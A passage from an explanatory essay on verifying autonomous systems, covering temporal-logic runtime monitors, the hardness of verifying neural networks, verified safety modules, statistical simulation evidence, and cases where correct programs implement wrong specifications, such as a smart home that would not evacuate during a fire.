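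Monitors can also watch for breaches of the rules themselves. They can detect a breach of G ¬(double ∧ over) as soon as a wheel touches the line. But no monitor can ever detect a breach of F *arrived*, because the car might still arrive later. Adding a deadline solves this. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses formulas of the form

G (s ⇒ F₍₀,K₎ t)

which require that whenever *s* happens, *t* follows within K steps. For instance, a car must set off within a fixed time after the light turns green. The monitor counts the steps and enters a violation state if the deadline passes. *ProbGuard* combines such rules with a probabilistic model in order to predict violations, since a warning that arrives after the wheel has touched the line is too late to prevent the offence.

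Monitors need to turn sensor data into statements that are true or false, which is difficult for statements like "the cup is on the shelf". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written definitions of such statements with a neural network that converts each observation into a list of numbers. The monitor then measures how close these are to the numbers for reference observations. In robot manipulation tasks, the monitor's verdicts closely matched what had actually happened. This result is experimental evidence, not proof, because the network can still give a misleading image numbers close to those of the reference. A monitor that uses the same camera as the planner may also make the same mistakes.

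### Learned controllers

Fisher and colleagues could check their agents because the agents' decision rules were explicit. A neural network has no explicit rules to inspect, and checking one exhaustively can take an enormous amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind language models, verification is EXPSPACE-complete and can require memory that grows exponentially. The paper acknowledges that these results do not mean that every restricted system is hard to verify.

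Engineers have responded by proving properties of a smaller part of the robot. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides the robot's software into a large learned controller, which interprets the scene and the task, and a small safety module, which produces the final action. The safety module receives a few readings from dedicated safety sensors and a limited signal from the controller. It is small enough that engineers can verify requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying inside the workspace. The researchers also moved one of the learned policies from simulation to a physical robot.

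This is close to a governor, since the verified module controls the output. The proof depends on the safety sensors and on a requirement that can be stated in terms of their readings. "Keep half a metre from any object" is such a requirement, but "do not interrupt a mourning family" is not, because no distance sensor can detect mourning.

Other methods rely on statistical evidence. *AS2FM* (2025), a tool for robots that use the common ROS 2 software, simulates a model until there is enough evidence about whether a property holds, instead of exploring every state. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use statistical checks while training a neural controller. Their method gradually enlarges the region in which the controller operates safely. It produces both the controller and that region, which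 a manufacturer could use to decide where a robot may work.

The strength of evidence from simulation depends on the number of runs. If 3,000 independent runs produce no violation, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true violation rate is below one in a thousand runs. A fleet that passes a million parked vans a year could still commit nearly a thousand violations. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the simulator.

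Engineers can also generate a controller from the rules instead of checking a finished one. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, reports a clear trend toward this approach, which researchers have used to plan how underwater vehicles collect data from sensor networks. The controller has a guarantee, such as a minimum probability of completing its task, provided that the probabilities in the model are right. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call for this kind of correctness by construction.

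### A correct program with the wrong rules

Verification can show that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to determine whether the specification is what people want. Tesla's cars apparently followed the seven conditions for a rolling stop exactly, so a model checker might well have approved the software, even though the conditions permitted an offence.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe getting this wrong themselves. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, it forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people being safe.

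When a fire broke out at night, the home would not evacuate anyone. The program had applied the principle correctly. People needed light to find their way out, but the program had classed having the lights on as bad, and the principle forbids using a bad means to reach safety, even though the overall value would have been +9. Dennis and Fisher do not mention that, on the values given, turning on the lights also breaks a separate condition that no intended consequence may be bad.

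Dennis and Fisher conclude that having the people affected approve a system's values in advance is not enough, because many of them would have missed the problem too. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, which would make the evacuation permissible. That seems sensible, but it reaches the answer everyone wanted by changing the description of the situation to suit the principle.

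One recommendation is to check separately that the program applies its rules correctly and that the rules give acceptable results in specific scenarios. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and its rules rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. A model checker tried every combination of available landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if there was no empty field. Such a check can cover every variation within a scenario, but only if somebody has thought of that scenario.

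Machine learning does not remove this problem. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They attribute it to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Training on examples means nobody has to write the full specification, but someone still has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a network classifies part of an image as a pedestrian with 83 percent confidence, then classifies it as a road sign with 67 percent confidence in the next, almost identical frame.

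*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one way to test the rules, the "ethical Turing test" that the Andersons and colleagues proposed. An ethicist faces the same dilemmas as the machine, and the researchers compare the answers. This can expose a bad rule, but a match shows only that the machine agrees with that ethicist.

A model checker could confirm that the car on Gerdes's street cannot always obey the double line and still reach its destination, but no proof can show which requirement the engineers should give up.
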